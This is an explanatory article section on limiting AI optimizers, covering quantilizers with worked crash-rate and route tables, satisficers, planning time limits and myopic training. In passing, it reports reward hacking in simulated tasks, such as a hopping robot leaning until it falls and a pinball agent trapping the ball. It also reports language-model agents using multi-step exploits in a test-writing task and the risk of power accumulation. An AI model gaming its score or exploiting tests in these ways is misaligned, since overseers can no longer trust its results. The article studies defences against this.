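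AI can also help find errors that no proof would reveal. In davidad's Open Agency plan, some AI services would generate histories that the world model allows but that would surprise people. Others would look for histories that satisfy the specification but that people would object to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. A person who examines such a case may notice an omission they would not have thought of otherwise. If the search finds nothing, the specification may be good or the search may have been too weak, so the search has to be at least as strong as the optimizer that will later use the specification.

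*Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI-written verified software but denies that it can substitute for other work on AI safety. It also argues that people who built such software instead of generally capable AI would not be competitive.

### Limiting the optimizer

If strong optimization makes errors more dangerous, designers could also weaken the optimizer. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, no matter how little information a proxy is allowed to contain, optimizing some proxy within that limit to some limited degree does better than leaving the system untrained. The theorem does not show how to find that proxy or the right degree of optimization. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early.

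*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of such limits. It argues that weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, both useful and harmful, and therefore reduces performance too much.

#### Satisficing and quantilizing

A satisficer accepts any action that scores above a threshold, much as a safety envelope permits any action inside it. Building another AI that maximizes the score may be a good way to reach the threshold, and the definition of a satisficer allows it.

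Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer to address this problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. Designers start with a base distribution, such as the actions that people would take, weighted by how likely each is. A quantilizer with parameter *q* ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their weights. If *q* is 0.1, it picks from the top-scoring tenth.

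If *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for any harm that the score ignores,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution)/*q*.

The bound holds whatever the harm is, so the designers do not have to identify it. In the wet-road example, they can use human approaches to the obstacle as the base distribution and rank them by speed. The car picks an approach before anyone knows whether the road is wet. In one of every 1,000 human approaches, the driver brakes too late for a wet road, and these approaches are also the fastest.

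| How the car picks its approach | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| At random from all human approaches | 1 in 10,000 |
| At random from the fastest 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the fastest 1 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| At random from the fastest 0.1 per cent | 1 in 10 |
| Always at the limit of the envelope | 1 in 10 |

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. If one human action in 1,000 is catastrophic, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 may cause a catastrophe on up to one choice in 100. There is also no human base distribution for tasks that nobody has done, and such tasks are among the main reasons for wanting advanced AI.

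Repeated choices greatly weaken the bound. Suppose some harm requires ten unusual actions in a row, and people take each independently with a probability of one in ten, so they cause the harm about once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer that picks separately from the top tenth at each step may take all ten actions every time. Designers can prevent this by applying the method once to whole policies, but then the system performs only as well as the best tenth of complete human attempts. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that costs are independent.

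Carey points out that the bound also assumes the score never understates an action's true value by more than a fixed amount. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in some human actions could offset large hidden harms in others. Human behaviour would then look harmless on average, but the top-scoring tenth of actions might contain the harms without the benefits.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent that optimized this score leaned forward until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers performed better than fully optimizing agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also did substantially better than simple imitation of human play on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than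 imitation on the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task of the three to which the guarantee applied. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of human games, so they only approximated the mathematical definition. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer in practice was an open problem.

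#### Limits on time

Designers can also restrict how far ahead an optimizer plans. Dalrymple suggests a time limit of some number of decades for the Open Agency plan. He argues in *A list of core AI safety problems* that a deadline makes accumulating power less useful, because the power has to produce results before time runs out.

A task's consequences can outlast its time limit. A plan to supply a city with water for ten years could succeed by emptying the aquifer in the tenth year. The specification therefore also has to cover the state in which the system leaves the world. A time limit of decades also does not help with errors that cause harm within seconds, as in the wet road example.

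Much shorter horizons can prevent some kinds of cheating. In myopic training, developers adjust an AI system based only on short-term results, so it has no incentive to set up an exploit that would benefit it later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this with feedback on whether each step deserved approval. Their language-model agents avoided multi-step exploits, including in a task based on writing software tests. The method still depends on the judgement of whoever approves the steps, and it does not prevent single-step exploits.

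*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and explores agents that have no utility function to maximize at all.

#### A small case of milder optimization

These methods limit the optimizer directly, whereas the Open Agency plan relied on its set of world models to rule out extreme plans. The commenter who asked for a very small example of this wanted the only passing policies to be "somehow more mild" than ordinary optimization, but not satisficers.

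Adding wet roads to the car's world model does not meet this request. At 20 m/s, the car would need to be 70.02 metres from the obstacle to accelerate, instead of 42.81, and the optimizer would run it at the new limit. If ice then cut the car's braking to 1 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 16.5 m/s.

Quantilizers come closer. Carey treats the possible errors in the score as an unweighted set and looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Suppose a delivery driver has ten routes that human drivers use equally often, which save 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 minutes. The routes may also have hidden drawbacks. The designers know only that these amount to an average of at most half a minute per route. The total is therefore at most 5 minutes, and all of it may fall on any one route.

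| Routes from which the system picks at random | Average saving (minutes) | Largest average hidden cost (minutes) | Guaranteed net saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The fastest two | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| The fastest three | 9.0 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| The fastest five | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| All ten | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Picking at random from the fastest three routes gives the best guarantee. Always taking the fastest route guarantees no better result than copying human drivers, because all the hidden cost may be on that route. Here the uncertainty makes milder optimization the best strategy, so nobody has to impose it separately. But the example involves a single choice, and it works only because the designers know an upper limit on the hidden cost of human driving. For the Open Agency plan, the set of world models would have to provide such a limit for long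 sequences of actions that no human has ever taken.
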